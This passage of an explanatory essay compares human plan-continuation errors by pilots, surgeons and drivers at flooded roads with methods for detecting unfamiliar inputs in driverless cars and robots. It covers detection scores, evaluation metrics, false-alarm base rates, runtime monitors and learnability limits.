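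Stopping late also carried risks. About 29% of the precautionary landings damaged the aircraft, compared with 17% of the flights into cloud. But none of the precautionary landings were fatal, while 12% of the flights into cloud were. A pilot in worsening weather may therefore be choosing between a fairly likely small loss and a less likely fatal one, and Batt and O'Hare suggest that this may help explain why some continue.

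Orasanu and colleagues also gave airline pilots two hypothetical situations. In one, after a four-hour delay, the pilots had to decide whether to take off despite possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose lift. In the other, bad weather was delaying their landing on Christmas Eve and the airport was about to close. In the first case 64% would have taken off, and in the second 66% would have diverted. Only 41% were cautious in both situations or took the risk in both, so caution did not look like a fixed trait.

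The pilots disagreed mainly about what the evidence meant. Those who chose to take off thought the shrinking losses of airspeed reported near the runway showed that the weather was improving, while those who waited thought they showed that the winds were unstable. Neither interpretation was clearly wrong. Of the pilots who chose the riskier option, 90% added precautions, such as taking off at full power. Of the pilots who eventually diverted, 68% had considered it at the first sign of trouble, compared with 30% of those who continued.

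Pilots who are good at reading a situation are not necessarily more likely to turn back. In *Cue-utilisation typologies and pilots' pre-flight and in-flight weather decision-making*, Wiggins, Azar and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots picked up and used relevant cues, then put 20 of them through a simulated flight in steadily worsening weather. Those who used cues better were more likely to continue as planned, while the others were more likely to descend or divert. The pilots who used cues better may have judged correctly that they could cope, or their skill may have made them overconfident. With only 20 pilots, the result could also be partly chance. The finding is still a reason not to treat a high score for noticing cues as a measure of caution.

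Pilots often continue a landing approach when the rules require them to abandon it. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point. The standard instruction is then to climb away and try again. The independent Flight Safety Foundation reported that 3–4% of approaches were unstable and that crews abandoned only 2–3% of those.

### Drivers and floodwater

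On 26 August 2015, researchers recorded how drivers responded to a "road closed" sign on a flooded road near Nowra, Australia. Gissing, Haynes and colleagues reported in *Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods* that 84% of the 154 motorists drove past the sign and into the water. One vehicle was a school bus full of children. A dry route was available, though the drivers may not have known about it.

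The sign had already warned drivers of the danger, so they had less to recognise for themselves. They still had to act on the warning, and many followed what other drivers did. Some went in only after another vehicle had, and some turned round after seeing someone else turn.

The drivers had some reason to be confident. The water was slow and between 10 and 30 centimetres deep, the barrier covered only one side of the road, and local people may have driven through floods there before. But 30 centimetres of still water can float a small car, and a driver often can't see whether the road underneath has washed away. In the 20 years to 2014, 81 people died in Australia while trying to drive through floodwater, 43% of the country's flood deaths.

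Some drivers know they should stop but drive on anyway. Peden, Gissing and Hamilton quote one who saw the closure signs and thought "I should turn around", but was panicking about being late for work. Then four-wheel-drives came through from the other side, and the driver decided to go. This driver noticed the danger and at first judged it correctly, but didn't act on that judgement.

Experience can make people worse at recognising when to stop, because risky choices often end without harm. The Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, surveyed 2,184 people, of whom 1,167 reported driving into floodwater. About 91% of those drivers said nothing bad had happened. If each crossing carried a 9% chance of trouble, a driver who made three crossings would have about a 75% chance of never having any. The true risk is somewhat higher than the survey suggests, because people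 who drowned could not answer it.

### When intuition deserves trust

The difference between the surgeons and the drivers fits an account by two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

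Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how. People who forecast political events decades ahead do not meet them, because their environment offers little to learn from.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Most crossings of flooded roads end well, so drivers learn that crossing is safe. Pilots probably learn a similar lesson from unstable approaches, because most of these also end in a normal landing.

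Unfamiliar situations are a problem for this account because nobody can have practised in them. Kahneman and Klein answer that experts who know what is normal can recognise when something does not fit, and they count this ability as a mark of real expertise. Some doctors, for example, realise that a case matches no familiar illness and start searching deliberately for the diagnosis.

People are much worse at detecting faults in their own judgement. Correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. People therefore cannot make Knight's second judgement, of how far to trust an estimate, just by how sure they feel. A safer test is whether they have had the chance to learn about this kind of situation, which is similar to checking whether a machine's input resembles its training data.

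Simple formulas often do better than experts when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8 and the rest showed no clear difference. A formula applies weak cues consistently, while people's judgements vary from day to day. But building a formula requires a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, so these results are little evidence of how machines would do in unfamiliar situations.

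### What standard people set for machines

"As good as a person" can therefore mean very different things. A car programmed never to pass a "road closed" sign would have behaved more safely than 84% of the drivers at the flooded road in Nowra, without judging risk at all. Driverless cars still have difficulty with floodwater, though, and Waymo has issued a recall over it. The surgeon who pauses at an unexpected tumour sets a much higher standard, because no list made beforehand contained that tumour and the surgeon works at normal speed when nothing is wrong. Crash rates can't show which standard a car has met, because most driving is routine.

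Automated systems can make plan continuation errors even though they do not get tired or want to get home. Designers can create this tendency by rewarding progress towards a destination more than caution. A system that learns by imitating recorded drivers could also pick it up from them, and recordings from Nowra would contain far more examples of drivers entering the water than turning back.

A fair comparison has to specify which people it uses and in what circumstances. If most experienced drivers agree that a scene calls for slowing down, that is a reasonable target for a machine. Where people disagree, as the surgeons did over the videos, a machine's decision can differ from one person's without necessarily being wrong. Testers should also be wary of human scores from a laboratory. A volunteer watching a film of a flooded road is not late for work and has no queue of cars behind, so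 will probably choose to turn back more often than the same person would on the way to the office.

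## How can a machine measure that a situation is unfamiliar?

Experienced people can often tell that something does not fit without being able to explain how. For a machine to do the same, engineers need a measure of unfamiliarity that software can compute as a number.

Most methods of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection follow one recipe. A formula gives each input *x* a score *u*(*x*), which should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Engineers choose a threshold λ, and the software raises an alarm when

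*u*(*x*) > λ.

Engineers normally choose the threshold λ using familiar data alone. They usually set it so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes. For a driverless car, they might set aside 10,000 ordinary road images, score them, and choose the threshold so that the 500 highest scores would raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is then 5%, as long as the roads stay like those in the images. This doesn't require any strange scenes, but it also doesn't show how many strange scenes would exceed the threshold.

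### How sure the classifier is

The simplest score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The field also takes its name from that paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

An image classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label on its list. A function called softmax then turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

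*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability, the largest probability *p*ᵢ that a classifier assigns to any class, as a sign of familiarity. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score for unfamiliarity, *u*(*x*) = 1 − max *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a classifier has three labels, cone, pedestrian and lorry, and computes logits of 4, 2 and 1 for an image. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The score is one minus the highest probability, or 0.16. If the alarm threshold is 0.30, the software raises no alarm. For an image of a fallen signboard, the logits might be 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The probabilities are then 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, the score is 0.49, and the software raises an alarm.

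The largest probability a classifier assigns is a poor measure of confidence on its own. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. It generally gave real digits even higher probabilities, so comparing these probabilities still separated noise from digits fairly well.

Softmax also discards information. Logits of 1, −1 and −2 produce exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, because only the differences between them count. Yet the lower logits suggest that no label matches the image very well. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, keeps this information:

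*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σᵢ exp(*f*ᵢ/*T*)

A higher energy means a less familiar input. Engineers can leave the setting *T* at 1, in which case logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −log 64.7 = −4.17, and logits of 1, −1 and −2 give an energy of −1.17. A threshold of −3 would flag only the second input as unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues tested a classifier of animals and vehicles on a photograph of a house number and on a familiar kind of image. Its top probabilities were almost the same, at 0.99 for the house number and 1.00 for the familiar image, but the energies were further apart, at −7.11 and −11.19. When the thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, top probability missed an average of 51% of the unfamiliar images across six sets, and energy missed 33%. Both scores use numbers that the classifier already produces, so they add almost no computation.

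### How far an input lies from the training examples

Before a network computes its logits, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. Images of the same kind tend to have similar features, so the distance between a new image's features and those of familiar images is another way to measure unfamiliarity.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average features μ꜀ of each class *c* in the training data. They also computed a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features φ(*x*), the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

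*d*(*x*) = min꜀ (φ(*x*) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ꜀)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly vary. For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input 3 units from the average on the first feature scores (3/1)² = 9. An input 5 units from the average on the second scores only (5/5)² = 1, although it is farther from the average.

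Lee and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on house numbers. With the cutoff set to let 95% of familiar images pass, the network's largest probability identified 32% of the house numbers as unfamiliar, and the plain Mahalanobis distance identified 55%. Combining distances from several layers of the network and making a small calculated change to each image beforehand raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 96%.

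The method assumes that the features of each class form a roughly oval cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it did not hold for their network. Their own score makes no assumption about shape. It scales every list of features to length 1 and measures the distance from the new input, *z*, to the *k*-th closest training example, *z*₍ₖ₎:

*r*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

One experiment used *k* = 50, measuring the distance to the 50th-nearest training image instead of the closest. This keeps a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. With the same network, the nearest-neighbour distance missed an average of 29% of unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. Results varied widely between image sets. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, missed 6% of the images in one unfamiliar set and 83.5% in another, so a good result on one kind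 of unfamiliar image does not reliably predict the result on another.

### Ensembles, generative models and world models

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Training pushes the networks towards agreement on the examples, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed such deep ensembles in 2017, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, list them among the common ways of trying to improve detection. A simple score is the variance of the probabilities *p*ₘ from *M* networks around their average *p̄*:

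*u*(*x*) = (1/*M*) Σ (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)²

On a clear road, five networks might put the probability that the lane is open at 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, a variance of 0.0002. At the half-closed lane they might give 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, a variance of 0.075. The wide spread in the second case shows that the result depends on chance differences in training, whereas the average of 0.68 alone would suggest only mild doubt. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring while a system is running.

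A generative model learns what the inputs themselves look like, not which label belongs to each. It can estimate how probable an image is, and the score is *u*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*). This seems the most direct measure of all, but Li and colleagues note that such models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. In 2019, Ren and colleagues suggested comparing two models:

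*u*(*x*) = −log [*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

Here *p*₀ comes from a second model that captures only general background patterns. Both models give a plain image a high probability, so the effect of plainness largely cancels in the ratio. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, shows that this ratio separates familiar from unfamiliar data better than the first model's probability alone.

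A world model predicts what a machine's sensors will pick up next, and the size of its error can be used to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, applied this method to a robot that reads gauges in an office and at an industrial site. They trained one world model on videos of successful readings and another on videos of known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. If both models made large errors on a new video, the software classed it as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar test videos contained glare, shadows or blur.

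When the researchers let 90% of the familiar calibration videos pass, the software correctly classified about 91% of the successes, known failures and unfamiliar videos alike. When they let 95% pass, it recognised only 77% of the unfamiliar videos, and at 100% it recognised none. At the 95% setting, the scores typically crossed their thresholds 2 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer could tell how the video would turn out. But on the real robot, one classification took about three minutes, mainly because the data had to travel to computers elsewhere. The test also included only 53 unfamiliar videos.

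Prediction error rises mostly when something changes. A strange scene that stays still can be easy to predict from one moment to the next, so the half-closed lane might cause a large error only as it comes into view.

### Measuring how good a detector is

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that do:

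true positive rate = unfamiliar inputs flagged / all unfamiliar inputs

false positive rate = familiar inputs flagged / all familiar inputs

Lowering the threshold for flagging an input as unfamiliar catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones by mistake. Many papers count familiar inputs as the positives, which reverses the terms. In those papers, a "false positive rate" (more clearly, a miss rate) of 65% at a true positive rate of 95% means that 65% of unfamiliar inputs are accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs are.

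To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

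A high AUROC sometimes results from a flaw in the test. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a road-damage detector with an AUROC of almost 1. The pictures of normal and damaged roads came from separate collections, taken with different cameras in different places, and the detector had learned those differences instead of what damage looks like. It also raised false alarms at ordinary lane markings.

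### Which shifts are easy and which are hard

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on pictures of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on foods, such as seven almond products or 12 varieties of wheat, then presented four kinds of unfamiliar image: other foods, non-food objects such as glass and stones, photographs from unrelated collections, and images with simulated camera faults or corrupted data.

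The table gives miss rates when 95% of familiar images pass, averaged over four sorting tasks. The GRAM method checks how features vary together at several layers of the network.

| Score | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 44% | 34% | 19% | 20% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 37% | 20% | 24% |
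| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 54% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 69% | 61% | 57% | 62% |

Scores based on features did better than those based on the final logits. For most of them, unrelated photographs were fairly easy to detect and other foods were hard. Some failures didn't involve a close resemblance. When the familiar objects were almond products, GRAM missed 93% of rye flakes, which is understandable, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts.

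Krumpl and colleagues argue that 5% false alarms are usually too many, since a sorting machine would throw away one in 20 good almonds. When they raised the share of familiar images allowed to pass from 95% to 99%, the average miss rate rose from 14% to 23% for GRAM and from 62% to 81% for the maximum softmax probability. They also show that AUROC can mislead. A detector called ViM had an AUROC of 0.94 on non-food objects but missed 32% of them at the 95% setting and 57% at the 99% setting.

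Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found 655 images of things that belong to none of the classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled an electric ray. They report that, with a strong classifier, the best of 21 detectors for each test missed 1% of a set of plant images, 21% of textures, 25% of places and 65% of the new images. These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because engineers cannot know in advance which one will best suit the unfamiliar images a system meets.

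More capable classifiers did only somewhat better. The best of eight missed 64% of the new images and the weakest missed 80%. Models that match images to text improved when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them a long list, written by a language model, of things similar to the 1,000 classes but outside them. The best of these models then missed 51%. When the list included the correct names, it missed only 6%, so its features contained the information needed to recognise most of these objects.

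As features improve, the choice of formula can matter less. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate detector on vision networks of three sizes. The average difference between their AUROC scores shrank from 0.093 on the smallest network to 0.005 on the largest.

The scores can also fail almost completely outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the strongest detector not trained on labelled examples of failure averaged an AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing.

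*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, counts unusual interactions between objects as a semantic shift. The almond and ImageNet tests cover new kinds of object rather than familiar objects in a new arrangement, so they are weak evidence about whether a detector would flag the half-closed lane.

### Why most alarms are false

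Benchmarks usually contain many unfamiliar inputs, whereas an ordinary road presents few. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and that a detector catches 95% of those, with false alarms on 5% of familiar images. Out of a million images, 100 are unfamiliar and 95 of them raise an alarm. The other 999,900 are familiar, and 5% of them, or 49,995, also raise an alarm. The proportion of alarms that are right is

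95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 1 in 500. If the software checks ten images a second, it produces about 1,800 false alarms an hour.

If half the inputs in a test set were unfamiliar, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group of inputs is much larger than the other.

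A single alarm is still somewhat informative, since an unfamiliar scene is about 19 times more likely after it than before. But a car that braked hard at every alarm would be useless and dangerous. For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 10,500 familiar images. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) therefore tests its monitor, which looks for odd behaviour in the objects around a car, under a strict limit on false alarms.

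### Pooling alarms over time

A monitor can cut false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms on different images were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. The chance of three correct alarms in a row at an unfamiliar scene would be 0.95³, or 86%. If one in 10,000 three-image sequences showed an unfamiliar scene, about 41% of these triple alarms would be correct, compared with 0.2% of single alarms.

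Real images are far from independent. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next. Waiting for a third alarm also adds 0.2 seconds at ten images a second, and the car that spotted the cones from 110 metres had only about half a second before it had to brake.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats recognising an unfamiliar situation as a problem of detecting a change quickly. Its monitor tracks the errors of software that predicts how other road users will move. The situation may become unfamiliar at an unknown moment, after which the errors follow a different distribution. Requiring a longer average time between false alarms in normal conditions generally increases the delay before the monitor raises the alarm about a real change.

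A classic method for such problems, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + log [*g*(*e*ₜ) / *f*(*e*ₜ)])

Here *e*ₜ is the error at time *t*, *f* is the distribution of errors in familiar situations and *g* is the distribution in unfamiliar ones. An error twice as likely under *g* as under *f* adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total, and one half as likely subtracts the same amount. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because the total cannot fall below zero, an hour of uneventful driving does not delay the next alarm. The method's weakness is that somebody has to estimate *g* for situations that nobody has recorded.

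Engineers can also set the threshold for whole stretches of time. Ho and colleagues based their thresholds on the highest score in each ten-second video, which avoids counting near-identical frames as separate evidence. This also makes it easier to see how often false alarms would occur. If one familiar video in ten exceeds the threshold, a robot working continuously in familiar conditions would raise a false alarm about once every 100 seconds.

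### Where monitors sit in a working system

Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which are part of the model they monitor, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A check on the maximum softmax probability is a filter. Filters need little extra computing, but a flaw in the model can also make the detector unreliable. Wrappers need more computing and often work with only one model, but engineers can build them to find that model's own mistakes, such as its failure to learn a traffic sign.

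A monitor in a driverless car can check camera images before the perception software uses them, the features and labels inside that software, or the path that the planner proposes. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring several of these together, along with computation delays and the flow of data between components. They warn that even a monitor that is right 99% of the time does not make a system safe, because the remaining 1% can include serious hazards.

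Monitors also need to detect both sudden and gradual changes. When the lights fail in a warehouse, a robot's next image is unusual. Crops around a farm robot grow so slowly that no single image stands out, and a monitor can detect the change only by comparing many recent images with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods Hodge and colleagues list, does this by finding the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the training images fall below a certain brightness and 55% of last week's images do, the gap is at least 0.25. A large gap may mean that engineers should retrain the model and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

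Engineers can use many of the same scores before release to find gaps in the training data or to decide whether a model is ready. Hodge and colleagues advise them to set the detector's performance requirements in advance, such as what share of unfamiliar inputs it must catch at a given rate of false alarms.

A single score above a threshold does not distinguish a blurred road sign from a type of sign absent from the software's training data, although the two may call for different responses.

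## Why do detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss what matters?

Most unfamiliarity scores come from a classifier trained only on familiar examples. Li and colleagues argue that such a classifier often lacks the information needed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so no formula applied to its output can recover that information. Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input would miss many of a system's mistakes, because systems also go wrong on familiar ones.

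### Features that training leaves out

Li and colleagues trained a network to label small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. The task required features that separate an animal from two kinds of vehicle, but none that separate a cat from other animals. When the researchers showed the network photographs of dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance, a score based on features, distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

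The researchers then estimated how well any formula could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of four larger networks, all trained on ImageNet. They built an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both. Engineers cannot build one for a working system because they do not have the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Even the oracle confused some familiar and unfamiliar images in the harder tests. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, but it is an estimate, because their oracle could only draw a straight boundary. A more flexible classifier might have separated more of the images.

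Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they also measure features unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar. Suppose that features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that a new object differs from familiar ones by 5 units on a single feature, which adds 25 to its squared distance. With ten features, familiar inputs have an average squared distance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the extra 25 stands out. With 1,000 features, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 45, so the extra 25 is well within the ordinary variation.

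When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so engineers would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect before choosing the features.

### Doubt about the label

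Another weakness of scores based on a classifier's final output is that they measure uncertainty about which label fits, rather than whether any label does.

A model can be very unsure how to label a familiar image because more than one label is correct. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. Li and colleagues found that scores based on a model's output separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

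Networks can also be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it gave real trucks. Larger networks were just as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes. One common detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence in its top class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this detector missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images.

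The researchers found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector based on the model's confidence scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, a source absent from its training data. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would also miss about 95% of these pairs.

### Remedies that help in part

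One remedy, outlier exposure, adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every label the same probability for those images. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this improved the detection of most new kinds of object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A self-driving car trained this way might detect strange obstacles more reliably but fail more often to recognise a pedestrian in the rain.

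Engineers can instead add an extra label for "anything else", but it covers roughly what they thought to include. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label. The network then gave bottles and cans that label fairly reliably, because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

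Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs by the disagreement among their networks, but more training data reduces that disagreement. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited familiar data would remove all uncertainty about the right settings for a network, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they tested this using a range of plausible settings for a network's final layer, detection got worse as the training data grew. This was a simple case because the rest of the network was fixed, and whole networks trained separately may still disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

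Larger networks did better. On the hardest set of images, the maximum softmax probability missed 83% with one of the smallest networks and 56% with the largest, which had trained on internet-scale data. Even for the largest network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. Detection also improved sharply when a network's early training had included the kinds of object later used as unfamiliar ones. Broad training may therefore help partly by making fewer things unfamiliar.

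A generative model estimates how probable an input is among familiar data, *p*(*x*). Li and colleagues argue that detection depends on a different quantity, the ratio

*p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x*),

and a model of familiar data supplies only the lower half. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones come from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats 2 and −2 as equally strange, and its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A very bad model, which puts the familiar mean at −100, treats larger numbers as stranger and reaches 0.92.

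The example shows that a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. But nobody would have reason to choose the bad model without knowing that the strange numbers lie to the right. If they lay to the left, with a mean of −2, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86.

A generative model can also rate common things as unusual if it divides them into many narrow categories. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the breeds will rate almost any dog as more unusual than any cat. Someone has to decide which differences matter for the detector's purpose.

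Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is flawed. Their evidence is strong for new things that resemble familiar ones, but the conclusion goes too far for very different inputs. In the tests on the industrial sorting machine, the best detector flagged all the unrelated photographs. Such a detector could help catch a broken camera or a corrupted image, even if it could not recognise a new arrangement of cones.

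The researchers also advise engineers to decide whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. Designers usually try to make a classifier give the same answer by day and by night. If they succeed, its answers will contain little sign of whether it is day or night.

### What learning theory rules out

Experiments cannot show whether a better method might solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their framework, a method is trained only on familiar examples and must then classify familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones. It succeeds on a class of problems if, as the number of training examples grows, its error approaches the lowest achievable at a rate that holds for every problem in the class.

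There is a proof that no single method of detecting unfamiliar inputs succeeds on every possible problem. In some problems, an input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. The best decision about it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and familiar examples contain no information about how common those are.

Fang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no single method succeeds on all problems, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. With standard networks and the usual detection scores, a method can succeed on all such problems without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the exception is of little practical help.

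*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a constructed example to show why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect. In a simplified version, one whole number from 1 to 100 is the unfamiliar input, and the other 99 are familiar and equally likely to occur. A detector sees 49 draws from the familiar numbers and must then decide which numbers to flag.

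At least 51 numbers have not appeared, and the draws contain no clue which of them is the strange one. If the detector accepts every unseen number, it always misses the strange one. If it flags every unseen number, it raises a false alarm on at least 50 of the 99 familiar numbers. If one input in ten is the strange number, accepting every unseen number is wrong 10% of the time, and flagging them all is wrong at least 45% of the time. Flagging only some of them gives an average error between the two.

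After about 300 draws, the detector could solve this problem by flagging every number it had not seen, because only about 5% of familiar inputs would be such numbers. But if there were a million numbers, it would need about 3 million draws. However many draws someone fixes in advance, the detector will fail if the list of numbers is long enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri therefore distinguish two notions of learnability. A class of problems is uniformly learnable if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every problem in the class. In non-uniform learnability, the number can depend on the problem, as long as the method eventually stops with a good answer. The number puzzle is learnable in this weaker sense, because the detector can keep drawing until new numbers hardly ever turn up and then flag everything it hasn't seen.

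Several detection problems that are not learnable in the stronger sense are learnable in the weaker one. If a gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the detector is learnable in the stronger sense too. Similar results hold without a gap if probability changes smoothly across inputs.

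Without such assumptions, even the weaker notion fails. If the inputs are points on a continuous line and the strange input is a single missing point, a detector could draw samples forever without ruling out the points it hasn't drawn. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that when a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) on every problem where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If α is 10%, the bound is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

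These theorems concern the worst problem in a class, so they do not imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may be easier than the worst case, and acknowledge that their theory still falls short of explaining why detectors do as well as they do in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude only that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They call it an "open question" whether detection is possible when new things closely resemble familiar ones.

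The positive results guarantee less than they may seem to. To rely on them, a manufacturer would have to know that dangerous scenes lie at least some distance from ordinary ones in the features its software uses, and the dogs whose features fell among those of the cats show that this can be false. Non-uniform learnability also gives the manufacturer no way to calculate beforehand whether a million miles of driving would be enough, or a billion.

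Some detectors that engineers already use give each input a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a 2021 proof by Zhang and colleagues that a single score generally leaves some changes undetectable. If two kinds of scene always get the same score and are equally common in training, the detector will produce the same scores in a town where only one of them occurs as it did in training. It therefore cannot register the change, whether or not the change is harmful.

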